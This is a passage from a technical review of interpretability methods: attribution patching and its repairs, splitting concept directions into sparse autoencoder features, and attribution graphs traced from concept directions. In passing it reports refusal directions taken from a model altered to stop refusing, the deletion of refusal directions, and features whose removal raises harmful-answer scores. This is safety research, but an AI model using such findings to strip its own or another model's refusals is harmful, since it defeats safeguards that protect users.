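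The estimates are also less reliable for large patches. Nanda compared them with real patching in GPT-2 small and found that they were poor for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer, but good for the other layers' outputs and for single heads. Normalisation is part of the reason. Lengthening the stream without changing its direction barely changes its normalised version, so the gradient along the stream is close to zero. A small addition usually points in a different direction and avoids this problem, but replacing the entire stream does not. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern for sparse features, with accurate estimates except in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, where they were too low.

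### Averaging, recomputing and freezing

Integrated gradients, the most general repair, averages the gradient at N points between the two values of c:

S_patched − S₊ ≈ (c₋ − c₊) · (1/N) Σ ∇_c S at the N points

With enough points, this gives the exact effect of the patch, because adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change. Marks and colleagues use ten points. The compute required grows with the number of points, and also with the depth of the model, because components that feed into one another need separate passes.

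AtP*, from Kramár and colleagues, makes two narrower changes. One is to recalculate the attention weights exactly when patching a query or key, and to use the gradient only from that point on. Doing this for every query and key takes less computation than two ordinary runs. But it doesn't improve the estimate for an earlier head that changes the query, because that estimate still passes through the flat part of the softmax.

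The second change, GradDrop, deals with cancellation. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. In the example above, blocking the layer that produces the compensating effect leaves an estimate of −2.0. If all of that effect passes through one layer of a ten-layer model, the average is about 0.22. This is still below the true size of 0.4, but the head no longer scores zero. Taking absolute values removes the sign, so someone tracing a concept would need another test to tell whether the head raises or lowers it.

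Relevance patching (RelP), from Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keeps the formula for attribution patching but changes the backward pass. It has four main rules:

- Treat attention weights as constants.
- Treat the normalisation scale as a constant.
- Treat a neuron's activation function as multiplication by a constant. The common function GELU, for example, can be written as z · Φ(z), and RelP freezes Φ(z).
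- Where the model multiplies two signals together, halve the gradient to each. Otherwise, a product of 3 and 4 would give a credit of 12 to both factors, 24 in total, instead of 6 each.

The third rule can correct a prediction that has the wrong sign. GELU dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, and its slope at z = −1 is −0.08. If a patch moves z from −1 to 1, the ordinary gradient predicts that the neuron's activation will fall by 0.17, but it actually rises by 1. RelP uses Φ(−1) = 0.16 as the slope and predicts a rise of 0.32, which is too small but has the right sign. Jafari and colleagues report the biggest improvements for MLP outputs and the residual stream. The largest was for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, where the correlation with real patching rose from 0.006 to 0.956.

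The first two rules are the same as in the frozen traces used to find source words, but RelP can continue through MLP layers, where recursive DFA has to stop. Like those traces, RelP doesn't show why a head attends where it does. For example, *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses RelP to build graphs of neurons and blocks all gradients through queries and keys.

Applied to the key at "great", where the true fall in S is 1.46, the methods give:

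| Method | Estimated fall in S |
|---|---|
| Gradient on the positive prompt | 0.03 |
| The same, with a second-order correction | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients with ten points | 1.59 |
| AtP* | 1.46 |
| RelP | 0 |

The second-order correction in *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) adds the next term of the Taylor expansion, ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in c and the matrix H describes how the gradient changes. Zhang and Wang also divide the size of this term by the size of the first estimate to get a reliability score. A score near 1 or above means the error may be as large as the estimate. In the example the score is about 3.5, which correctly identifies the estimate as unreliable, even though the correction recovers little of the missing effect. For large patches, they split the change into several steps and correct each one.

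Their experiments suggest that repairs aimed only at the patched component will often be insufficient, because the curvature that matters comes mostly from the rest of the network's response. That curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the component's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated. In GPT-2, one head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by real patching but 27th by attribution patching. Its reliability score was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th. The score would not flag the toy MLP layer, though, because the slope there is constant on each side of zero, so the second-order term is zero.

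*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) patches a few components exactly and uses the errors in their estimates to correct the estimates for the rest. This works because a component's error tends to be similar across prompts for the same task.

Components that end up in an explanation still need to be patched, whichever of these estimates is used. Kramár and colleagues rank all components by their estimates, then patch them starting from the top, which removes the false positives. To check for components that the ranking missed, they patch random subsets of the remainder and use the results to calculate an upper limit on the size of any missed effect.

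## How is a concept direction broken into sparse features?

Heads and layers often handle several concepts at once, so it can be hard to say what a component found by a trace does. Sparse features are usually easier to interpret. We can use them to split the concept score on a particular prompt, or to rewrite the vector w as a sum of feature directions. A feature can matter a great deal in one of these tasks and not at all in the other.

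### Splitting the score on one prompt

For a residual stream x, an SAE's encoder gives each feature i an activation f_i. Its decoder then adds up the feature directions d_i, each multiplied by its activation, plus a constant vector b. This sum never matches x perfectly. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, study the leftover vector ε, the SAE's error. Including it makes the split of the concept score exact:

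S = Σ f_i (w · d_i) + w · b + w · ε

This holds however bad the SAE is, because ε contains everything the features miss. Here is a made-up split for a pair of film reviews:

| Term | w · d | Activation, positive / negative review | Adds to S, positive / negative review | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Praise" feature | 0.5 | 4 / 0 | 2.0 / 0 | 2.0 |
| "Film" feature | 0.05 | 10 / 10 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 |
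| Bias | | | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0 |
| Error | | | 0.8 / −0.2 | 1.0 |
| Total | | | 3.4 / 0.4 | 3.0 |

The most active feature explains none of the gap between the reviews. The error makes up 24% of the positive review's score but a third of the gap, so its share of each is worth reporting.

An SAE's overall accuracy is an average over every direction in the stream, so we can't use it to work out how large w · ε will be. Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of x could predict between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. This suggests that SAEs consistently miss some parts of the space. If w lies partly in one of those parts, the error will contain some of the concept on every prompt. A larger SAE may not help much, since the larger ones mostly did poorly on the same tokens as the smaller ones.

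### Rewriting the direction itself

The second task doesn't involve a prompt. We look for a few features whose directions add up to w:

w ≈ Σ α_i d_i

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) approximates a concept direction as a weighted sum of sparse features, with coefficients α_i that can't be negative. The length of the difference between the direction and this sum measures how well the features fit, with a shorter length meaning a better fit. The number of features used measures how complex the decomposition is.

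The quickest approach is to rank features by the cosine between d_i and w. This finds candidates, but they don't necessarily add up to w, and several may represent the same thing. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) notes that the usual training objective doesn't directly penalise near-duplicate feature directions. The top cosine does show how much of w a single feature can account for. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which compares features with directions for personas such as "evil" and "sycophantic", the highest cosine was 0.380, so that feature can account for only 14% of the direction's squared length.

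Gradient pursuit instead chooses features one at a time and takes their overlap into account. Smith (2024), in *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, describes a version for SAE features:

1. Set every coefficient to zero, so that the leftover vector r is w.
2. Calculate d_i · r for every feature, and select the one with the highest value.
3. Adjust the coefficients of all the features selected so far. Each one changes in proportion to its own d_i · r, with a common step size that shortens r as much as possible.
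4. Set any negative coefficient to zero, and recalculate r = w − Σ α_i d_i.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a chosen number of rounds.

The older method of matching pursuit never changes a coefficient once it has set it, which causes errors when features overlap. Suppose that w = 2A + B = (2.6, 0.8, 0), and that the dictionary also contains A′, a near-duplicate of A:

| Feature | Direction | Cosine with w | True coefficient | After 2 rounds | After 6 rounds |
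|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | 0.96 | 2 | 2.60 | 2.08 |
| A′ | (0.96, 0, 0.28) | 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.81 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.95 |

Cosine ranks A′ above B. Gradient pursuit starts with A and gives it a coefficient of 2.6, which is too high because B points partly the same way. That leaves r = (0, 0.8, 0). A′ is at right angles to r, so the second round selects B. The coefficients now match those from matching pursuit, and later rounds move them towards 2 and 1. Solving exactly for the best coefficients after each selection would give 2 and 1 after two rounds, but Smith preferred gradient steps because they run well on the chips used for language models.

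A′ also shows why the two tasks need separate lists. Its coefficient in w is zero, but w · A′ is about 2.5, so on a prompt where A′ is active, it raises S by about 2.5 per unit of activation. The split of that prompt's score should therefore include A′.

### Why the encoder can mislead

It is tempting to skip all this and feed w to the SAE's encoder. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, explain why this goes wrong. Before its activation function, the encoder calculates

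p_i = e_i · x + b_i

where e_i is a vector of weights and b_i is a constant for that feature. If w is the difference between the streams x₊ and x₋, feeding it in gives

e_i · w + b_i = (p_i on x₊) − (p_i on x₋) + b_i

A feature with the same value on both prompts should get zero, but it gets b_i instead.

Mayne and colleagues tested this on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B with a direction for corrigibility, meaning a willingness to be corrected or modified. They computed the direction as a difference of means on multiple-choice questions. When they fed it to an SAE with 16,384 features, feature 4888 was the most active, with an activation of 95.04. The same feature was also the most active for a vector of zeros, at 89.06, and four of the top five features were the same for both vectors. The top two features for corrigibility were also the top two for directions representing six other behaviours,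 including sycophancy and refusal.

Scaling w up to the length of an ordinary activation doesn't fix this. Ordinary activations point strongly away from feature 4888 whatever the text, and the encoder adds a constant of 86.20 to compensate. Subtracting one prompt's activation from the other's removes that shared component, and scaling the difference doesn't restore it.

The encoder also can't return negative activations, which are often needed to represent a difference between prompts. Of the features active on either the corrigible or the contrasting answers, 51.2% were more active on the contrasting ones. Depending on the behaviour, 44 to 58 of the 100 features that changed most had negative changes.

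Forbidding negative coefficients can also make the encoder activate the wrong features. Feature 14004 was active mainly on the contrasting answers, so its coefficient should be negative. The encoder gave it zero and instead activated feature 3517, which was rarely active on either set of answers. The two features' directions have a cosine of −0.82, so a positive coefficient on 3517 can partly replace a negative one on 14004. For example, if both directions have length 1 and w is −1 times the direction of 14004, the best non-negative fit using only 3517 gives it a coefficient of 0.82.

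Smith's version of gradient pursuit avoids the encoder's constants but also doesn't allow negative coefficients. If we allowed them, the algorithm would have to choose between less of feature 14004 and more of feature 3517. Mayne and colleagues suggest that both descriptions may be valid, depending on which activation we add w to.

### Encoding the prompts before subtracting

Mayne and colleagues propose encoding each prompt separately and subtracting afterwards. For a difference of means, this gives another exact equation:

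w = Σ (average f_i on positives − average f_i on negatives) d_i + difference in average error

The encoder now receives only ordinary activations, the decoder's constant cancels, and coefficients can be negative. But the result includes the errors from both sets of prompts. *SAE-SSV* (2025) starts from the same difference of average activations and optimises it into a steering vector.

Some evidence suggests that the negative terms matter. Conmy and Nanda, in the same update as Smith, studied a steering vector for weddings in GPT-2 XL, made by subtracting "I do not talk about weddings constantly" from "I talk about weddings constantly". A vector built only from recognisable features of the positive prompt steered much worse than the original. In a related test, subtracting three to five features that were active only on the negative prompt improved steering a lot. Conmy and Nanda couldn't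 explain why, since those features seemed to relate to the word "constantly".

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, applied the method to refusal in a small chat model, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat. They trained two SAEs of the same size, one on web text and one on chat conversations. With the chat SAE, the three largest coefficients were:

| What the feature responds to | Coefficient |
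|---|---|
| The end of a harmful request | 1.55 |
| The end of a harmful request, often a sexual one | 0.92 |
| The end of a harmless request | −0.79 |

They then kept only the features with the largest coefficients and refitted those coefficients to match the refusal direction. The web-text SAE needed more than 32 features to match the direction better than the chat SAE did with one. Yet the two SAEs explained similar shares of the overall variance on chat text, 75% and 81%. It therefore makes sense to check how well an SAE reconstructs w itself before interpreting the decomposition. The comparison covers only one model, with one SAE per dataset.

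### What gradient pursuit recovered

*SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* uses gradient pursuit to break down a refusal direction in Phi-3 Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. The direction came from comparing the model's weights with those of a copy altered to stop it refusing. Gradient pursuit rebuilt the direction from two features related to refusal, one of which responds more to apologies. Another fitting algorithm produced the same two features, and so did encoding harmful and harmless prompts separately and subtracting one result from the other.

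This agreement is better evidence than the steering results. Deleting a refusal direction rebuilt from a few features worked better than deleting the original, without reducing the model's score on a general knowledge test. But the original may not have been a very good refusal direction, the test used only 100 samples, and performance fell with more or fewer features.

Breaking the sycophancy direction into features was less successful. The direction came from multiple-choice questions, and its three features responded to answers (some wrong), repeated phrases, and text after a multiple-choice answer. None of these is obviously about flattering or agreeing with a user, so the direction may partly represent the format of the questions. The rebuilt vector also steered the model less effectively than the original. One feature was most active on the correct option in 56.1% of questions from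 the knowledge test, but the sycophancy features were much weaker at this on another dataset, TruthfulQA. In two Gemma models, no small set of features reproduced the effect of the sycophancy vector.

Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) report similar difficulties in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*. They decomposed task vectors, which are average residual streams from prompts that demonstrate a task, such as giving antonyms. In Gemma-1-2B, the encoder returned mostly irrelevant features, and gradient pursuit couldn't preserve the vector's effect with only a few features. They had more success when they started with the encoder's coefficients and adjusted them to keep task performance high and the coefficients small. Across several models, this removed 50–80% of the active features while maintaining the effect. The remaining features explain how the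 vector affects the output, which may differ from what the vector contains.

Another option is to train an SAE on differences between activations, as Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) do in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*. Differences are then the SAE's normal input, and a decrease in a concept can have its own feature. Their SAEs have only 16 features. A direction for unsafe answers included features for refusing requests or calling them illegal. In one of four settings, removing one of these features from the direction raised its score for producing harmful answers from 0.06 to 0.35, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other three settings, the score stayed below 0.1. When tracing, part of the score along an "unsafe" direction could therefore come from components that write refusals. Hiramatsu and colleagues warn that the features depend on the SAE's random starting point, its size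 and the sample of training data.

### From a list of features to a trace

Either list can provide starting points for tracing further back. From the split of a prompt's score, we take the features with the largest f_i (w · d_i), or those for which this value changes most between a contrast pair. From the decomposition of w, we take the features with the largest coefficients and check that they are active on the prompt, because an inactive feature has no activation to trace. Both lists cover features at the target layer. Similarity to w isn't enough to rank features at earlier layers, because later layers transform their inputs, so *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* uses a gradient instead.

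Kharlapenko and colleagues decomposed task vectors into sparse features that are active just before the model completes a task. They then traced back from these and found features at earlier tokens that detect which task the examples demonstrate. Disabling the detecting features also disabled the later ones.

A large error term limits how much such a trace can explain. In the film review example, a trace that starts from features can account for at most two thirds of the gap. Choosing features more carefully at the target layer recovers little of the rest. When Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit on Gemma-2-9B, the unexplained variance fell by only 3–5%. Direct attribution to heads and MLP layers doesn't have this error term because it doesn't use an SAE.

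A cut-off can also remove split features whose combined contribution is large. If 30 features each add 0.1 to S, they add 3 in total, but a cut-off of 0.2 removes them all. Adding up the contributions of similar features before applying the cut-off avoids this. Tracing only the largest feature may also find a route that applies to only some prompts. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that different types of refusal share a core of features, but that each type has more specialised ones too. A trace from the core could therefore miss how the model recognises a particular kind of request.

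## How is an attribution graph built from a concept direction?

Splitting a concept score into sparse features shows which features are present at the target layer, but not what activated them. Finding that out requires tracing the features back through MLP layers, which recursive DFA can't do. An attribution graph makes this possible by replacing each MLP layer with a transcoder, a sparse substitute that predicts the layer's output from its input. Researchers at Anthropic published the standard algorithm in 2025, and *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source version.

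### From transcoder features to a graph

For each feature i, a transcoder calculates an activation

a_i = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i)

where x is the normalised residual stream that the MLP layer reads, e_i is a vector of weights and b_i is a constant. It then predicts the layer's output as Σ a_i d_i plus a constant vector, where d_i is the direction that feature i writes.

When a feature is active, its activation is the dot product of e_i with the residual stream, plus a constant. A concept score has the same form, with w in place of e_i, so we can trace the feature the same way we trace the score.

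The other nonlinear parts are the attention weights and the normalisation scales, and the algorithm freezes both. A vector that a feature adds at one token can then reach the target in only two ways: it stays in the residual stream, or attention heads copy it to a later token. Both are linear, so a single matrix J can describe their combined effect. The steps are:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record the attention weights, the normalisation scales and every active feature at every token.
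2. Start with w at the target layer and token, and run one backward pass that doesn't enter any MLP layer.
3. Score each active feature by a_i d_i · (Jᵀw). This is how much the feature adds to S without going through another feature.
4. Choose a feature with a large score and repeat steps 2 and 3 from there, using e_i in place of w.
5. Continue back to the embeddings, then remove the nodes and edges that matter least.

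In the toy model with "great" and "terrible", the transcoder needs only one feature, with e = (0, 1) and d = (1.5, 0). On the positive review, the attention head adds (0, 2), so the feature has an activation of 2 and adds 3 to S. Tracing back from e then gives (0, 1) · (0, 2) = 2, which comes from the word "great". The graph is

"great" → feature → S

with edges of 2 and 3, plus an edge of 0.5 from the last word's embedding straight to S. Direct attribution found only the MLP layer, but the graph also finds the word behind it.

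The head is part of the edge between "great" and the feature, not a node, so finding which head carried the signal requires splitting that edge by head. The graph includes only active features. On the negative review, the feature's input is −2 and its activation is zero, so the graph contains only the 0.5 from the last word and nothing that indicates the review is negative.

### Error nodes

Transcoders don't reproduce MLP layers perfectly, so the graph has an error node for each layer and token, which holds the layer's true output minus the transcoder's prediction. With these nodes, the contributions to S add up exactly, apart from constants. But no edges lead into an error node, so the trace stops there. If the toy feature wrote (1.2, 0) per unit of activation, it would add only 2.4 to S, and the other 0.6 would come from an error node and couldn't be traced further. Hanna and colleagues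 warn that graphs can miss important mechanisms when much of the signal comes from error nodes.

Software bugs can also make error nodes too large. According to Decode Research's *Releases*, the release notes for circuit-tracer, a January 2026 update fixed a bug that had done this in some graphs of Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma 3. The bug affected skip transcoders, which have an extra linear connection from input to output.

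Arora and colleagues avoid error nodes by using the model's own MLP neurons as nodes instead of transcoder features. They keep a neuron if its activation multiplied by its gradient is more than 0.5% of the target, which is the sum of the model's five highest output scores. They cite earlier evidence that such graphs are about as sparse as graphs of SAE features. A concept score could replace the output scores as the target, though they didn't try this.

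### Cross-layer transcoders

An ordinary transcoder covers one MLP layer. If several layers in a row strengthen the same signal, the graph contains a chain of near-identical features. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) lets a feature read from one layer and write to that layer and all later ones, with a separate vector for each. A feature's contribution to S is then

a_i Σ d_i,s · (J_sᵀ w), summed over the layers s up to the target

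Suppose a feature in layer 5 has an activation of 2, and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to S through layer 5, 0.2 through layer 8 and 0.3 through layer 12. For a target after layer 12, the feature contributes 2.0 through a single edge. For a target at layer 10, the layer 12 part doesn't count, so the contribution is 1.4.

Hanna and colleagues note that CLTs give sparser graphs but are harder to train. Because the graph credits an early feature with part of what later MLP layers add, its shorter paths can also hide a step that one of those layers performs.

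### Pruning

Even a short prompt activates thousands of features, so the graph is pruned. The usual algorithm first scores each node's influence on the target. It divides the absolute size of each edge by the total absolute size of all edges into the same node, multiplies these fractions along each route to the target, and adds up the routes. It then keeps nodes in order of influence until they account for a chosen percentage of the total, and does the same for edges. The circuit-tracer package page on PyPI, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, gives defaults of 80% for nodes and 98% for edges. Because these percentages are based on absolute sizes, they don't measure how much of the net concept score is kept.

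### Can circuit-tracer start from a concept?

In November 2025, Hanna and colleagues described circuit-tracer as starting from the model's output. By default, it traced the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer covered 95% of the probability. It could also trace functions of the output scores, such as the difference between two tokens' scores.

Since version 0.4.0, from February 2026, the tool has accepted any vector whose length matches the width of the residual stream. The example in Decode Research's notes is the difference between two words' unembedding vectors, which applies to the residual stream at the end of the model. The notes don't mention an option to start the trace at an earlier layer. If a concept direction w comes from layer 14 and the trace starts after the last layer, the graph explains the final stream's dot product with w. That includes everything layers 15 and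 above wrote along w, and the concept may lie along a different direction by then. Starting at the layer where the researchers fitted w avoids both problems.

### Concept-Targeted Attribution

Palit and colleagues start the trace from a concept direction at its own layer, a method they call Concept-Targeted Attribution. They used CLTs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B and studied four concepts:

- **Toxicity:** toxic sentences and detoxified rewrites of them.
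- **Sentiment:** positive and negative film reviews.
- **Reasoning:** questions that need several facts and questions that need one.
- **Truthfulness:** true and false statements, including ones about cities and Spanish–English translations.

Each direction is a difference of means between classes of text. Each class has 5,000 texts, a fifth of which are set aside for validation. The target is the last token at the belief layer, the layer where the average positive score rises fastest.

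For 50 prompts per concept, they built one graph from the concept score and another from the next token. They then sorted the features into those found only in the concept-score graph, those found only in the next-token graph, and those found in both. They switched off each set in turn and recorded the concept score and how often the most likely next token changed, which the table shows as a percentage in brackets.

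| Model and concept | Score before | Probe-only features off | Output-only features off | Shared features off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, toxicity | 102.52 | 41.28 (0%) | 101.82 (100%) | 36.50 (38%) |
| Gemma, sentiment | 28.31 | −12.11 (0%) | 28.70 (100%) | 0.57 (30%) |
| Gemma, reasoning | −21.44 | −16.39 (0%) | −20.91 (92%) | −11.24 (17%) |
| Gemma, truthfulness | 41.87 | 29.84 (25%) | 41.84 (100%) | 2.93 (67%) |
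| Llama, toxicity | 0.43 | −0.10 (0%) | 0.43 (100%) | 0.67 (78%) |
| Llama, sentiment | −0.47 | 2.40 (0%) | −0.48 (100%) | 0.45 (25%) |
| Llama, reasoning | 0.60 | 0.39 (0%) | 0.57 (100%) | −0.33 (58%) |
| Llama, truthfulness | 0.11 | 0.11 (0%) | 0.09 (100%) | 0.08 (17%) |

The result is clearest for toxicity in Gemma, the example from the start of the report. The probe-only set had about 190 features, and removing them reduced the score by 60%. The output-only set had about 347 features. The separation is weaker for truthfulness.

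Llama's truthfulness score, already a doubtful target, hardly moved under any of the three interventions, and there were only about 11 probe-only features to remove. Llama's sentiment result is also odd, because Palit and colleagues say that removing the probe-only features reduced the score's magnitude, but the score went from −0.47 to 2.40, which is much further from zero. The features clearly affect the score, but they aren't simply its source.

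### Are there two separate mechanisms?

Palit and colleagues call these results a clean double dissociation, a term from brain research. In the classic case, two patients have different injuries, and each has lost an ability that the other has kept. By analogy, the model would have one mechanism for representing a concept and another for choosing the next word.

Layer order guarantees part of this result, because removing a feature after the target layer can't change the concept score S. Palit and colleagues say they extracted both graphs at the belief layer, but they don't say they removed later features from the output graphs. The feature counts suggest that they didn't. In Llama, the truthfulness target is at layer 1, and its probe graph has about 23 features. The output graph for the same prompts has about 371, almost the same as the 372 in the output graph for toxicity, whose target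 is at layer 14. If the output graphs stopped at the target layer, the one for truthfulness should be far smaller.

Removing Llama's output-only truthfulness features therefore barely changes the score, mostly because of where those features are. This is less of a problem for targets in late layers. Gemma's toxicity target is at layer 22 and the model's last layer is 25, although many output-only features could still be in those final layers. Llama's sentiment target is at the last layer, so only features in that layer could come too late to affect it. Removing the output-only features for sentiment changed every next token but moved the score by only 0.01. This is better evidence of a separation, but the probe's accuracy at that layer is only 63%.

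Even for features before the target, the selection makes this outcome likely. A feature is output-only because pruning dropped it from the probe graph for having little estimated influence on S. If the estimates are reasonably accurate, removing the feature should hardly change S. Likewise, removing a probe-only feature should hardly change the next token. The experiment is therefore a useful check on the attribution scores, but a weaker test of whether the model has two mechanisms.

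The shared features are the main evidence against a clean separation, because much of what produces the toxicity and truthfulness scores also affects the next token. In Gemma, removing about 166 shared features lowered the toxicity score by 66, more than removing the probe-only features did, and changed 38% of next tokens. For truthfulness, removing the shared features eliminated 93% of the score and changed two thirds of next tokens.

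The paper also reports no control with random features. Removing several hundred active features might change the next token regardless of which graph they come from. A stronger test would remove only features before the target layer and compare the effect of removing each set with that of removing the same number of random features, matched for layer and activation.

It is also unclear which version of the four directions Palit and colleagues traced. In the main text, they say they made the directions orthogonal by subtracting from each one the parts that lie along the earlier ones. In the appendix, they say they traced the raw difference of means throughout. They treat the low cosines between the directions (at most 0.069) as a property of the model, but they measured these cosines after the subtraction, which makes them small by design. If the raw directions overlap, a trace of one concept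 may find features that write another.

The pruning is also unclear. The appendix describes keeping the features that explain 80% of the effect "on the final logit", meaning the score of an output word. Read literally, this would mean that probe graphs are also pruned by effect on the output. That is hard to reconcile with the results, because such pruning would tend to remove features that move the concept score without changing the next token. The wording probably comes from the standard output graph, and probe graphs probably use the probe score instead of the logit.

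A narrower but useful finding remains. In Gemma, a large part of the toxicity score depends on features that can be removed without changing the model's next word, so a trace from the output would have missed them.

### What the graphs contained

Palit and colleagues also tested which features predict how strongly the probe responds to a prompt. They recorded which of 100 features were present in each prompt and fitted a linear model to predict the probe's score from them. This worked best for toxicity, where the correlation between predicted and actual scores was above 0.66 at every layer and reached 0.86 at layer 10. The two first-layer features for insults and swearing contributed most to the prediction, and each shifted the predicted score by more than 17 points when present.

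For the other concepts, the most informative features often reflected the dataset:

- The top sentiment feature was present in 87 of 100 prompts and about equally active on positive and negative reviews, so it can't indicate which kind a review is.
- One reasoning feature appeared in 71 graphs for multi-step questions and none for single-fact questions. It responds to comparisons such as "formal or casual", so it may be detecting a common question format.
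- One of the main truthfulness features responds to place names. The dataset includes many statements about cities, but the true ones contain place names as well.

The top sentiment feature is also the toxicity feature for swearing and slurs, but in the sentiment analysis Palit and colleagues describe it as marking the style of film reviews. At least one of these labels must be incomplete. A graph with inaccurate node labels may still have accurate edges.

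Graphs for different prompts varied a lot, but they shared a core set of features. The most predictive features appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. Graphs for different concepts had little in common, even for truthfulness and reasoning, whose belief layers in Gemma are next to each other. The overlap between those two was always below 0.07, measured as shared features divided by all features in either graph.

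### Predicting probe accuracy from the graph

The shape of a graph may also indicate how accurate the probe is. Palit and colleagues calculated 35 measures of each graph, such as its number of nodes and how concentrated the influence was, and averaged them over 100 prompts for every concept and layer in Gemma. They trained a regression to predict the probe's validation accuracy from these averages. On combinations of concept and layer left out of training, the rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.91, and the regression explained 84% of the variance. A baseline that used only each layer's average accuracy had a correlation of 0.08. For toxicity, influence tended to be concentrated in fewer nodes at layers where the probe was more accurate.

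The 0.91 probably overstates how well this would work in a new setting. The test held out individual layers, so the training data usually included the layers on either side. From the middle layers on, graphs for neighbouring layers share about 90% of their features, and probe accuracy tends to change gradually with depth. The regression model could therefore do well by interpolating between neighbouring layers.

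Leaving out a whole concept is a harder test. In Gemma, the correlation was still 0.93 to 0.95 for sentiment and reasoning. In Llama, it ranged from −0.74 to 0.48 depending on the concept. Llama's overall correlation was 0.81, but it fell to 0.34 after subtracting each concept's average accuracy, and the confidence interval then included zero.

Building the graph requires w, and fitting w requires labelled texts. Palit and colleagues suggest that the graph's shape could show, without labels or a probe, how well a model has encoded a concept, but anyone with those texts can measure the probe's accuracy directly, with much less work.

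### Running forward from an injected concept

All of these graphs trace a concept score back to whatever produced it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) instead builds graphs in which the concept vector is the source. The study adds a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the residual stream of Gemma3-27B at layer 37 of 62, then prompts the model to say whether it detects an injected thought. The graph shows how the injection leads to the answer.

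Let s be the strength of the injection and y a measure of the output, such as the score for "Yes" minus the score for "No". A forward pass calculates ∂a/∂s, which is how fast each feature's activation changes with the injection. A backward pass calculates ∂y/∂a, which is how fast the output changes with each feature. A feature's importance is the product of the two, added up as the strength grows from zero to its full value:

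importance = (1/Δy) ∫ (∂y/∂a)(∂a/∂s) ds

where Δy is the total change in the output. Both factors are necessary. Suppose that feature A rises by 3 per unit of injection and each unit of A raises y by 0.1, while feature B rises by 0.5 and each unit of B raises y by 2. A responds more strongly to the injection, but B passes on 1.0 to the output and A only 0.3.

At each layer, the importances of all features at all tokens, together with those of the SAE's errors, add up to 1. An edge between two features measures how much of the effect passes through both. The backward graphs freeze attention, but this method lets the attention weights change as the injection gets stronger, so it can include effects on where heads attend.

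In the graph for "bread", features for food and some features unrelated to bread led to a feature in layer 45 that responds to text just before an emphatic "no". The injection suppressed this feature, which made the model less likely to deny noticing anything. The researchers had already found this feature and about 200 others that promote "No" by direct attribution to the "Yes" and "No" scores. When they reset these features to the values they have without an injection, the model's detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

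The route can also change with the model's state. The researchers trained a second vector that makes the model report injections more readily. For all 28 concepts they tested, adding this vector as well made the layer 45 feature matter less and features in the last few layers matter more.

A forward graph can't show which components write a concept, because the researchers inject the concept's direction into the model. It shows which features respond to the direction and pass its effect on to the output, which is evidence about whether the model uses the concept. However, an injected vector can be much stronger than anything ordinary text would produce, and the model may respond to it as an anomaly. Features that respond to an injected sentiment direction, for example, would therefore need to be checked on real reviews.

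## How does the choice of baseline change the answer?

In the earlier example, direct attribution gave 2.0 to head A, 0.8 to head B and −0.5 to MLP layer C. These amounts compare each component with one that adds nothing. Often, though, we want to know why one text scores higher than another. We then subtract a baseline from each component's amount, in this case what the component adds on the lower-scoring text.

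Suppose the text is a positive film review. We could compare it with a matched negative review, or with the average over general web text:

| Component | Positive review | Negative review | Web average | Positive minus negative | Positive minus web average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.9 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Total | 2.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

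B contributes most when the baseline is the negative review, but A contributes most when the baseline is web text. A responds to any review, while B responds to whether the review is positive or negative. C's contribution is negative against web text because C lowers the score on both reviews. It is positive against the negative review because C lowers the positive review's score by less, which accounts for 0.4 of the gap between the two reviews.

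Both rankings are correct, but they suit different questions. Someone studying how the model represents sentiment needs B, while someone investigating why a sentiment monitor gives high readings on every film review needs A.

### What each baseline cancels

| Baseline | Holds constant | Cancels | Unusual state if pasted into the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | The text itself | Nothing | Often |
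| Dataset average | Whatever the dataset's texts share | The component's typical output | Sometimes, because no real text may produce the average |
| Matched contrast prompt | Topic, length and grammar | Everything the two prompts share | Less often, but the pasted value can conflict with the rest of the text |
| Random other prompt | Only what all the prompts have in common | The typical output, after many draws | The value is real but may not fit the text |
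| Noise on chosen words | The other words | What the component writes without those words | Often |

When the baseline is an average, the result depends on which texts we average. If we average only the two reviews above, the differences are 0.05, 0.7 and 0.2. These are half the differences for the contrast pair, and B's is again the largest.

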